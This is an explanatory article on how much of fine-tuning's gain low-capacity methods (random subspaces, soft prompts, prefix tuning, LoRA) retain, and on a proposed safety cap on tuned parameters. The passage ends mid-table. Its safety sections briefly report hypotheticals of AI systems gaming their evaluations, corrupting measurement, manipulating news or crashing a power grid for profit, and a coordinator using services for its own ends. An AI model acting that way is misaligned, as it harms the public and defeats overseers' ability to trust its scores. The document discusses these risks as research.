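# Whether low-capacity tuning captures most of the gains from optimizing AI systems

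## What is tuned in an AI system and why someone would cap it

Tuning an AI system means adjusting it after its initial training so that it does better at some task. Most such systems now centre on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities. The model before tuning is called the base model. Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. Low-capacity tuning can change only a small number of parameters or a short text, such as a compact add-on to the weights or a page of instructions.

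Developers mostly choose low-capacity tuning to save memory and money. A more speculative reason is safety. If small changes deliver most of the improvement, a developer could forbid larger ones and lose little, and this might limit what the tuned system can become. Experiments can measure how much of the improvement small changes keep, but it is harder to determine whether small changes are also safe.

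### What tuning can change

Weights are the largest part of an AI system that can be tuned. An adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to some of them. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, writes the correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. In a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, a square weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA correction to it with an inner width (rank) of 8 holds 65,536. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that the software places before the input, where word vectors would normally go, leaving the weights unchanged. Twenty of these vectors in the same model contain 81,920 numbers, and they need not correspond to readable text.

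Other tuning targets are written in plain language. Instructions state the task and how to do it. Demonstrations are worked examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with a good answer. A person can write both by hand, or a program can search for versions that score better, which is called prompt optimization.

The scaffold, the code around the model calls, can also be tuned. It covers control flow, tools, memory and error handling, and it matters most in a pipeline, a system of several model calls and tools joined by program code. A pipeline for hard factual questions might run a search, have one model call summarize the results, have another write a follow-up query for whatever is missing, and have a last call compose the answer. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a set of modules plus control-flow logic. Each module has a set of weights and a prompt,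 which includes its instructions and demonstrations. Tuning then means choosing the prompts and weights that give the highest expected score for the system's final output, with the control flow held fixed.

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey of 26 tuning methods, draw the boundary wider. They treat the system as a graph whose nodes perform operations and whose edges route the results. A node can have numerical parameters (weights, but also single settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is) and textual parameters such as prompts. Some methods leave the graph alone and tune only these. Others add nodes, rewire edges or rewrite the whole workflow as Python code. The survey's objective covers all of it:

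maximize over Φ: (1/N) Σᵢ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

Here Φ is the entire system, qᵢ is one of N training queries, mᵢ is the information needed to grade the result for that query, such as the right answer, and μ is the score. Tuning a whole system against a measure of its final results is called outer optimization. The formula does not score the intermediate steps.

A hard cap would let the tuning process set at most K independent quantities, called its tuned degrees of freedom. A penalty on size is weaker, because tuning can still exceed any given size if the score rises enough to outweigh the penalty. Agrawal and colleagues do include a hard limit in their problem, but it is on the number of rollouts, each of which is one complete attempt by the system plus its grading. That limits how long the search can run, but not how large a change it can make. Counting K is easy for an adapter but hard for a page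 of English, which is one reason to measure capacity in bits instead.

### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Someone collects inputs paired with good responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. It does this by minimizing the negative sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The designer can read every target response before training begins.

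In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, so it needs no example outputs. A program scores each attempt, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. The algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the basic version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so all passing attempts get the same reward regardless of how they reached it.

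GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training pushes the probability of each attempt up or down in proportion to its advantage. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

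The choice of method is separate from the choice of what to tune. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO can each adjust every weight or only an adapter. Prompt optimization usually uses a different method. In GEPA, a prompt optimizer by Agrawal and colleagues, a language model reads a log of the pipeline's attempts and the grader's comments, then drafts a revised prompt for one module. The optimizer keeps the revision if the score on a small batch of tasks goes up. Comparing GEPA with GRPO therefore varies both the size of the change and the kind of feedback, so if GEPA scores higher, that does not by itself show that the extra parameters were useless.

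### Bounded services and outer optimization

The safety case for restricting tuning draws on an older debate about what advanced AI will look like. Much early writing on AI risk imagined a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) instead described a large collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. In a summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

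Drexler's standard example of a bounded task is translation. A translation system may need enormous knowledge of history, engineering and psychology, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Its score does not depend on effects on the world next year, so training does not reward plans about next year. Drexler argues that strong optimization for a bounded task narrows a system, provided the objective penalizes the use of computing resources. Abilities that use resources without helping with the task tend to disappear, just as a race car has no room for a load of passengers. He also separates development from use, so that a finished service can stay fixed while engineers test it. Reviewing *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler judged that its abstract model fitted the world of language models quite well, although the technology had diverged far from what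 he expected.

A collection of bounded parts can still behave in ways that none of the parts does. Drexler himself warns that coupled services could develop unintended "agent-like behaviors" and calls for more study of when this happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it may be unreasonable to say a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour well. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly claims that interactions alone can give a system a high degree of functional agency, even when the individual agents are much simpler. It defines functional agency as the ability to act toward a goal, model outcomes and adapt when the link between actions and outcomes changes.

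Outer optimization provides a more direct route. In the comments under his summary, Shah describes one conception of the danger, in which optimization pressure is applied to an integrated system as a whole, similar to end-to-end training, until the entire system is "pointed at" a goal. He contrasts this with connecting a service that makes plans to one that executes them, without such training. Tuning the connected services on their final results would remove much of that contrast. Ought (2022), the lab behind the research assistant Elicit, describes how joint optimization affects the parts, using the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess with three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. Because training optimized all three jointly for reward, that network need not represent anything a person would recognize as the state of the game. Ought argues that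 even if a system starts with a sensible division of labour, tuning everything on a global metric soon makes the components impossible to interpret in isolation.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo argues that the risk in Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) lies in whatever coordinates the services. Combining modules to perform arbitrary new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world and perhaps very long episodes. An overseer trained to do this may be dangerous if it is goal-oriented, since it could use the modules for its own ends. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the loop for efficiency and give the consolidated system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

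Drexler's argument about race cars and buses weakens part of this worry. If the pipeline's task is bounded, outer optimization should sharpen its focus on that task, and Drexler devotes a chapter to showing that end-to-end reinforcement learning is compatible with a world of services. The pipelines that Agrawal and colleagues tune answer questions, solve mathematics problems and verify claims, and these tasks end once the pipeline gives an answer. The worry is strongest when the score depends on long stretches of activity in the world, such as a year's profit, so it concerns the metric at least as much as the breadth of the tuning.

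### The argument for a hard cap

One response is to keep outer optimization and ration it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Outcome-driven tuning can find strategies that no designer chose.
2. Fewer tuned degrees of freedom leave less room for such strategies.
3. Tuning with few degrees of freedom loses little performance compared with full fine-tuning.
4. So a hard cap on the tuned degrees of freedom is a cheap safeguard.

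Several sources state outright that optimization can produce strategies nobody chose. Ought expects outcome-based systems to game their evaluations eventually, because a proxy for success cannot fully distinguish what seems good from what is good, and corrupting the measurement may be an easier way to score well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* notes that rewarding outcomes may reward an unaligned process. Drexler imagines a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the money in certain accounts, and asks how it might raise the value of a short position by manipulating news or crashing a power grid. These are arguments and hypotheticals, but the mechanism is fairly clear from how reinforcement learning assigns credit.

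The claim about room has weaker support. Drexler lists model size among the points at which developers can constrain a system, and Ought argues that limits on opaque computation and neural memory lower the risk of a model hiding extensive knowledge. Both points concern the size of the system. A cap on tuning leaves a very large base model in place with all its existing abilities, and a small adjustment may be enough to bring one of them into use. Neither source gives the further argument needed to show that small changes, like small systems, have less room.

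The closest thing to a cap in this literature is Ought's search engine example. Designers break the judgement of a search result into understandable questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a module for each. They then use users' ratings to train only a tiny neural network that combines the modules' outputs. Ought adds that the world would likely be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization", but doesn't say how small. *Bounded AI might be viable* makes a related proposal to keep a system's impact on the world limited and interruptible. Neither Drexler and Ought nor Shah and Ngo, who replied to Drexler, combine the four steps into a proposal to cap tuned parameters.

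On performance, these authors lean toward end-to-end training. Ought concedes that it could almost always do better on any one metric, and that vision and language processing both began with structured systems and then abandoned them. Shah and Ngo make the same point against Drexler. But they are comparing systems that people designed in pieces with systems that training shaped as a whole. A capped system can still learn from final results, only with fewer settings to adjust, so the historical record counts against premise 3 only in part. Measurements of small updates are better evidence.

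The word "cheap" in the conclusion depends only on premise 3, while whether the cap improves safety depends on the other two premises. The premises are also in some tension. If a few thousand numbers can hold nearly everything useful that full fine-tuning would have added, they may also have room for something harmful. The argument works only if unwanted strategies need more room than wanted ones, at least on the tasks where anyone would apply the cap.

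The limit would have to be hard because of commercial pressure. In a comment on Ought's essay, Ivan Vendrov expects strong pressure on the people who maintain a modular system to optimize it end-to-end for the outcome metric, and doubts they would keep it modular. Under that pressure, they would accept a penalty whenever the gain was large enough. Vendrov also leaves open whether fine-tuned models have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. The case for a cap rests on a guess that the answer depends on how much the fine-tuning could change.

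### Measuring what a cap gives up

Whether a cap loses "little" depends on the yardstick. The natural one is retained gain:

retained gain = (capped score − base score) / (full-tuning score − base score)

Suppose a base model scores 60 on a test, full fine-tuning raises the score to 80, and capped tuning raises it to 74. The capped system reaches 92.5% of the full-tuning score (74/80), but the untuned model already reaches 75% (60/80). Full tuning added 20 points and capped tuning added 14, so capped tuning kept 70% of the gain. A statement that a method "reaches over 90% of full fine-tuning" can describe either the share of the score or the share of the gain, and the share of the score makes any method look better if its base model was already good.

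Retained gain also has weaknesses, because both ends of its scale depend on how much effort the experimenters put in. The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Case | Base | Capped | Full tuning | Share of score | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 74 | 80 | 92.5% | 70% |
| Better base prompt | 70 | 74 | 80 | 92.5% | 40% |
| Full tuning stopped early | 60 | 74 | 76 | 97.4% | 87.5% |
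| Full tuning run for longer | 60 | 74 | 88 | 84.1% | 50% |

The capped system performs equally well in every row. If full tuning scores below the capped system, retained gain exceeds 100%, which may reflect a poor full-tuning run more than the effect of the cap. When full tuning adds only two points, a one-point measurement error in the capped score changes retained gain by 50 percentage points.

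Real comparisons have both problems. Agrawal and colleagues tune a pipeline for multi-step questions whose second search step starts from a one-line prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized version runs to about a page and explains what a second search is for. An engineer's first serious draft would probably have covered some of this, which would have made the measured gain smaller. Their GRPO run used 24,000 rollouts, while they note that recent work with the method typically uses up to hundreds of thousands. A longer run might have scored higher, which would have made the prompt's share of the available gain look smaller.

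## Early measurements with random subspaces and trained prompt vectors

The first evidence that tuning might need few degrees of freedom came from image classifiers. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) kept networks at full size but strictly capped the degrees of freedom by letting training move the weights only along a small number of randomly chosen directions. Other researchers soon applied the method to pretrained language models. Around the same time, two groups found that they could steer a frozen model with a few trained vectors placed in front of the input. The claim that small updates keep nearly all of the gain comes from these experiments, although some of them measured something weaker.

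### Training inside a random subspace

Suppose a network has D weights. Li and colleagues draw random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze both. Training adjusts only a vector z of d numbers, and the network runs with the weights

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Each column of P is a direction in the space of all weights, and the matching entry of z sets how far the weights move in that direction. Since z starts at zero, training begins from the usual initial weights. Changing a single entry of z shifts nearly every weight a little, so the method limits the number of independent adjustments but still allows all the weights to change.

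A toy problem shows why this can work. Suppose 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten constraints, with the first hundred summing to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a constraint. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost surely contain a solution, while a nine-dimensional one almost surely won't. More generally, if the solutions form a flat set of dimension s in a D-dimensional space, a random subspace needs D − s dimensions to reach it. Li and colleagues call this number the intrinsic dimension.

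Nobody knows the solution set of a real network, so the researchers estimate the dimension by experiment. They train with a small d, increase it, and note where performance first crosses a threshold. Requiring performance indistinguishable from ordinary training gave unstable estimates, sometimes nearly as high as D, because they depended on tiny differences in accuracy. The researchers settled on a threshold of 90% of the ordinary network's performance, and the resulting dimension is now called d90.

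| Problem | Weights in the network | d90 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels, fully connected network | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photograph collection (ImageNet), convolutional network | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
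| Simulated walking humanoid | 166,673 | 700 |
| Atari Pong from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

Across 20 fully connected networks for MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights were mostly redundant. Because d90 changes so little, it shrinks as a percentage of the weights as networks grow, so a tiny percentage is less impressive than it sounds.

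The random-label result suggests that tasks requiring a lot of memorization may not fit under a cap on trained numbers. Shuffled labels leave no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorize 50,000 arbitrary answers, which took about 3.8 trained numbers per label. ImageNet also needed more than 500,000 trained numbers, or 40% of that network's weights, but Li and colleagues ran short of time and memory before finding a reliable value.

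### The move to pretrained language models

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) used the same equation but let θ₀ be the weights of a pretrained model. For RoBERTa-Large, a text-reading model with roughly 355 million weights, an ordinary random matrix with 1,000 columns would fill 1.42 terabytes. The paper therefore used the Fastfood transform, which replaces the matrix with a product of simple ones: two copies of a Hadamard matrix (a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s that mixes every entry with every other), a random shuffle, random sign flips and random rescaling. Applying these takes about D log d steps and doesn't require storing the full matrix.

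They also tried a layer-aware variant. Layers of a language model specialize, so a task may need large changes in some and hardly any in others. The variant gives each layer i its own trained scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ P(z)ᵢ

For a model with m layers, m of the d trained numbers are these scales and the remaining d − m make up z, so the total stays the same.

The main experiments used two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether two sentences from news articles are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it judges whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. For every model and dataset, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates in each, and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score. The d numbers also had to determine the weights of the new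 layer that turns the model's output into a yes or no.

| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

At four bytes each, the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large take up 828 bytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues add that the true minimum is probably lower, because random directions are a crude choice.

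To see where the low numbers come from, they retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d90 on six datasets after every 10,000 steps, searching between 100 and 4 million dimensions. d90 fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though the pretraining data did not include the tasks. Harder tasks had higher values throughout. ANLI, a set of adversarial reasoning questions, needed far more dimensions than judging whether a Yelp review is positive. Larger models also tended to have lower d90, but this comparison used published models from different families, because training one family at many sizes would have cost too much. Part of the size trend could therefore come from differences in how developers trained the models.

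### Ninety percent of the score

The threshold in all these experiments is a share of the score. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' example, a fully tuned model has 85% accuracy, so the target is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5%. On MNIST, a share of the score is nearly the same as a share of the gain over guessing, because guessing among ten digits gets only about 10% right. If ordinary training scores 98%, the threshold is 88.2%, which keeps 89% of that gain.

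On MRPC the two differ a great deal. According to label counts that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) published with *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, 68.4% of MRPC's validation pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answers "yes" therefore scores about 68%. This is a natural base score, since a pretrained model with an untrained answer layer has no way to do better than guess. Suppose full fine-tuning reaches 90%. The threshold is then 81%, and

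retained gain = (81 − 68) / (90 − 68) = 13/22 ≈ 59%

If full tuning scores 85%, a method can pass the threshold with only half of the gain. If full tuning scores 75%, the threshold falls to 67.5%, and the program that always answers "yes" would pass without any trained numbers. The threshold is somewhat stricter on QQP because the larger class makes up 63% of the pairs. If full tuning scores 90% there, passing requires two thirds of the gain.

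So in the famous RoBERTa-Large result, about 200 numbers capture somewhat more than half of what full fine-tuning adds on MRPC. Capturing 90% of the gain in the same example would require an accuracy of 87.8%, and d90 doesn't measure how many dimensions that would take. It could take many more, since the requirement rose sharply when Li and colleagues asked for parity with full training.

The trends in d90 are more reliable than the individual values. On a task like MRPC, the threshold is stricter for strong models, because a model with a full score of 90% must keep 59% of its gain, while one with a full score of 80% must keep only a third. This tends to raise d90 for strong models, yet stronger and longer-trained models still had lower values.

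### What later work found about random subspaces

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For flat, endless solution sets, this agrees with the toy problem above. For any bounded set, however, the intrinsic dimension under this definition equals the total number of weights. In three-dimensional space, a random line is certain to hit an endless wall but can miss a poster. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest tolerating a small chance of missing, or counting near misses as solutions. An intrinsic dimension then means little unless the tolerance is reported with it. They note that the accuracy threshold of Li and colleagues already introduced such a tolerance implicitly.

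Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, trained a limited set of numbers that a random map converted into changes to a network's weights. They measured how many numbers were needed for half of the training runs to come within a fixed margin of the fully trained network's loss on the training data. Among other models, they tuned bert-tiny, a small pretrained language model, to classify sentences from the SST-2 sentiment dataset. They froze its word embeddings and let the random map change the remaining 413,314 weights. This took 1,792 or 2,560 trained numbers, depending on the type of random map, or 0.43% to 0.62% of those weights. Two small image classifiers trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%.

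This comparison suggests that pretraining makes tuning low-dimensional, but Cheng and colleagues caution that it is not controlled, because the models, datasets, training budgets and success criteria all differ. They also warn against generalizing from one small language model and one task to large language models. Much of the contrast in percentages may reflect the size of the networks. In absolute terms, the image classifiers needed between 939 and 6,144 numbers, a range that includes both bert-tiny values. A vision transformer with 1.8 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached its target with 0.02% to 0.03% of its weights, although that target was easy because the reference network had only 36% accuracy.

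Reaching a training-loss target is also easier than matching a well-trained network on new data. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, the halfway point on CIFAR-10 was about 6,000 trained numbers. When Cheng and colleagues trained the reference network more carefully, none of the dimensions they had originally tried reached its lower loss. In a separate comparison with more training images and matched procedures, random-subspace training scored 90.33% on test images against 89.95% for full training, but it used 1,048,576 trained numbers, or 9.4% of the weights. The number required for the same architecture and dataset can therefore be about 6,000 or up to about a million, depending on how success is defined. The choice of optimizer has a smaller effect. On one network, switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent with momentum raised the requirement by a factor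 of 1.6 to 2.

The study also helps explain why random directions work. Near a good solution, the loss often rises steeply in a few directions and hardly changes in most others, so a subspace needs only enough dimensions to get the steep directions right. The number needed also depends on how the solution lies relative to those directions. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss, rotating the move from the starting point to the solution, while keeping its length fixed, changed the number of dimensions needed by a factor of up to 37.

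In a quadratic approximation of a small image network, starting from partly trained weights roughly halved the distance to the solution but raised the required dimension from 431 to 744. Pretraining may therefore not help simply by starting the model close to a solution.

### Prompt tuning

Unlike random directions, which are chosen without regard to how a language model works, soft prompts use the channel through which the model already receives its instructions. In the version that Lester and colleagues named prompt tuning, the trained vectors enter only at the input. For each training example, the algorithm computes how the loss would change with each entry of these vectors, then updates only the vectors. A prompt of p vectors with e entries each therefore has p × e trained parameters.

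Lester and colleagues tested this on T5, a family of Google models in five sizes. These are the counts for a prompt of 100 vectors:

| T5 size | Weights in the model | Trained numbers | Trained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 51,200 | 0.066% |
| Base | 248 million | 76,800 | 0.031% |
| Large | 783 million | 102,400 | 0.013% |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 204,800 | 0.007% |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 409,600 | 0.004% |

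On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning lagged behind full fine-tuning in the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched even a stronger baseline that fine-tuned one model on all the tasks together. This is better evidence than d90, because equal scores mean that prompt tuning retained about 100% of the gain, whatever the base score. The largest model also did well with a single trained vector of 4,096 numbers, whereas most of the smaller ones needed longer prompts, with little further benefit beyond 20 vectors. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods for tuning few parameters, reports that prompt tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning at about 10 billion weights. It adds that soft prompts slow the model down somewhat because they add input to process.

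T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps marked with special symbols, so it had never produced ordinary text. Before freezing the models, Lester and colleagues therefore trained all their weights for another 100,000 steps on continuing normal passages. Without this step, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label on many tasks, though skipping it had little effect on the largest. A soft prompt seems to need a base model that can already produce the right kind of answer, or one large enough to be steered into it.

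Written prompts did much worse at the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, against 89.3 for a fully fine-tuned T5-XXL. Vectors could be trained on thousands of labelled examples, too many to fit in a prompt. The trained prompts made little sense to a reader, although individual vectors often lay near clusters of related words, such as different forms of "technology".

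### Prefix tuning

In a transformer, the architecture behind these language models, each layer computes a key and a value for every token. The layer then compares later tokens with the keys to determine how much of each value they take in, a process called attention. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds trained keys and values for a few imaginary tokens in every layer. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, this meant training between 250,000 and 500,000 numbers, or roughly 0.1% as many.

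Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary neural network, trained both, and kept only the resulting prefix. Training therefore adjusted more parameters than the 0.1% that remained. But the finished change has no more degrees of freedom than the stored prefix, so the stored size is the relevant count for a hard cap.

The results depended on the task. When the model had to turn tables of facts into sentences, the prefix roughly matched full fine-tuning. It scored 69.7 against 68.2 on restaurant descriptions and 46.4 against 46.2 on a broader dataset, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written references. The prefix fell behind when a different model, BART, had to summarize BBC news articles. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, while a prefix with 2% as many parameters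 as the model scored 36.05 and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that the summarization dataset had four times as many examples, that its articles were 17 times as long as the tables, and that summarizing may be a more complex task. With only 50 to 500 training examples, the prefix beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU, and the advantage shrank as the data grew.

Li and Liang also tried training vectors only at the input, as in prompt tuning. The best BLEU score on restaurant descriptions fell to 62.2, from 69.7 with trained vectors at every layer. This fits the pattern that Lester and colleagues found, since GPT-2 Medium is far smaller than the models in which input vectors matched full fine-tuning.

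Prompt tuning and prefix tuning sometimes did better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia and then tested it on textbook questions, where prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. Full fine-tuning was ahead on two of the six unfamiliar datasets, by less than two points. Li and Liang tested GPT-2 Medium on descriptions of unseen categories and measured 45.6 BLEU for prefix tuning and 27.7 for full fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller in GPT-2 Large, at 47.7 against 43.1, so full fine-tuning may do less harm to a larger model's performance on unfamiliar material.

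### Directions learned from other tasks

Researchers can also learn directions from earlier tasks instead of drawing them at random. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, first trained a separate soft prompt of 76,800 numbers for each of 100 language tasks. They then trained two small networks, one to compress each prompt into 250 numbers and the other to expand those numbers back into a working prompt. For a new task, they froze the expanding network and trained only its 250 inputs.

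On the 100 original tasks, with new training examples, this method recovered 97% of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning. On 20 tasks not used to build the subspace, it recovered 83%. Both figures are average ratios of scores, so they have the same weakness as d90, and they compare the method with prompt tuning rather than full fine-tuning. Each task had only 16 or 32 training examples. The drop from 97% to 83% suggests that the frozen expanding network stores some of the knowledge about the original tasks, which the count of 250 tuned parameters leaves out.

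*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) reports an even smaller number. It extracts directions from the paths that weights follow during full fine-tuning, and combining one saved model from each of several tasks gave a shared subspace with only eight dimensions. But a subspace built from finished solutions contains those solutions more or less by construction. Eight numbers can pick out one of the known tasks, which is much easier than learning an unfamiliar one. A limit on the number of directions therefore means little without a rule about who chooses them and from what data. Low-rank adapters avoid this problem because they learn their directions during tuning and include them in full in the parameter count.

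### What a prefix cannot express

Prefix tuning leaves the model's own computation unchanged, and this limits what it can do. Consider a single attention step. Without a prefix, the output for a token is a weighted average of the values vⱼ of the tokens it can attend to:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and depend on how well the token matches each of the keys. A one-token prefix with value v₀ takes a share α of the attention, which gives

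output = α v₀ + (1 − α) Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The prefix can add a chosen vector and reduce the attention on the real tokens, but it cannot change the proportions among them. If the model gives the word "bank" four times as much attention as the word "river", a prefix that takes half of the total reduces their shares from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, and the ratio is still four to one. If a task needs "river" to count for more than "bank" at this step, the prefix cannot make that change, but an update to the weights that compute the keys could.

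This restriction holds strictly only when a layer's inputs are fixed. The vector that the prefix adds in one layer changes the next layer's inputs, which can shift the proportions there. A deep model that already has many useful computations gives a prefix more of them to use, which may partly explain why soft prompts improve with model size.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that one can build a transformer that approximates any function in a broad class when given the right prompt. The class consists of functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. The proof approximates the class with a finite list of functions, assigns a prompt to each, and constructs a transformer that computes whichever function the prompt indicates. The prompt therefore only selects among functions already built into the transformer. The guarantee does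 not extend to ordinary pretrained models, and even the specially built transformer fails on some functions outside the class.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from probability theory. It treats a pretrained network as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses its input as evidence about which one applies. A prompt adds evidence that can shift the probabilities the network assigns to those tasks, but no prompt can reach some targets, which require a change to the weights. For example, suppose a predictor was trained only on flips of fair coins and two-headed coins. Depending on the flips in its prompt, it will put the chance of heads on the next flip between 50% and 100%. No sequence of flips will make it put the chance of tails at 90%, though a small amount of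 weight training on a biased coin could.

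## Low-rank adapters in supervised training

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes a model's weights, unlike a trained prefix. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes it as the standard method for fine-tuning large models. A single number, the rank, controls an adapter's size, so researchers can reduce the rank step by step and measure the effect on performance.

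### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then uses

W' = W + (α/r) BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the correction. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, each a weighted sum of the input's entries, and B turns those r numbers into an adjustment to the layer's output. At rank 1, the adapter can respond to only one feature of the input and can push the output along only one direction. Each further rank adds another such pair.

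Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the tuned model is at first identical to the base model. Changing A has no effect until B is no longer zero. After training, a developer can add the correction to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the base model, unlike one with a soft prompt.

The two thin matrices contain r(d + k) numbers. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the rank-8 adapter's 65,536 numbers are 0.39% of the matrix's weights. This share grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 3.1% at rank 64 and 12.5% at rank 256. A large model contains hundreds of these matrices. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, rank-16 adapters on every matrix in its layers contain about 40 million numbers, and rank-256 adapters contain about 640 million. A low-rank update can therefore be small relative to the model and still contain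 hundreds of millions of numbers.

### The original claim

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *LoRA* that because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, the change to each weight matrix might also have a low rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, an adapter with 4.7 million trained parameters scored 73.4% at translating questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. The adapter scored higher than full fine-tuning at judging whether one sentence follows from another, 91.7% to 89.5%. Rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 when the researchers adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer.

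Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They wrote in a footnote that if a task were in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small rank. Their own tasks used English text and required short outputs, so the base model already had much of what it needed.

### Larger gaps on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used harder material to train Llama-2-7B in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-answer pairs, either 73 million tokens about programming or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, with up to 16 passes through the data. They put adapters on all the matrices in the transformer layers and searched for the best learning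 rate (the size of each training step) separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The coding test, HumanEval, consists of short Python programming problems, with solutions checked by unit tests. The mathematics test, GSM8K, consists of grade-school word problems. The retained gains in the table are calculated by assuming that the untuned model solves 13% of HumanEval and 15% of GSM8K, roughly the scores Meta published for it.

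| Training | Adapter rank | Adapter score | Best full fine-tuning score | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 22.4% | 26.3% | 71% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 20.3% | 29.3% | 37% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 16 | 35.8% | 49.7% | 62% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 41.7% | 49.7% | 78% |
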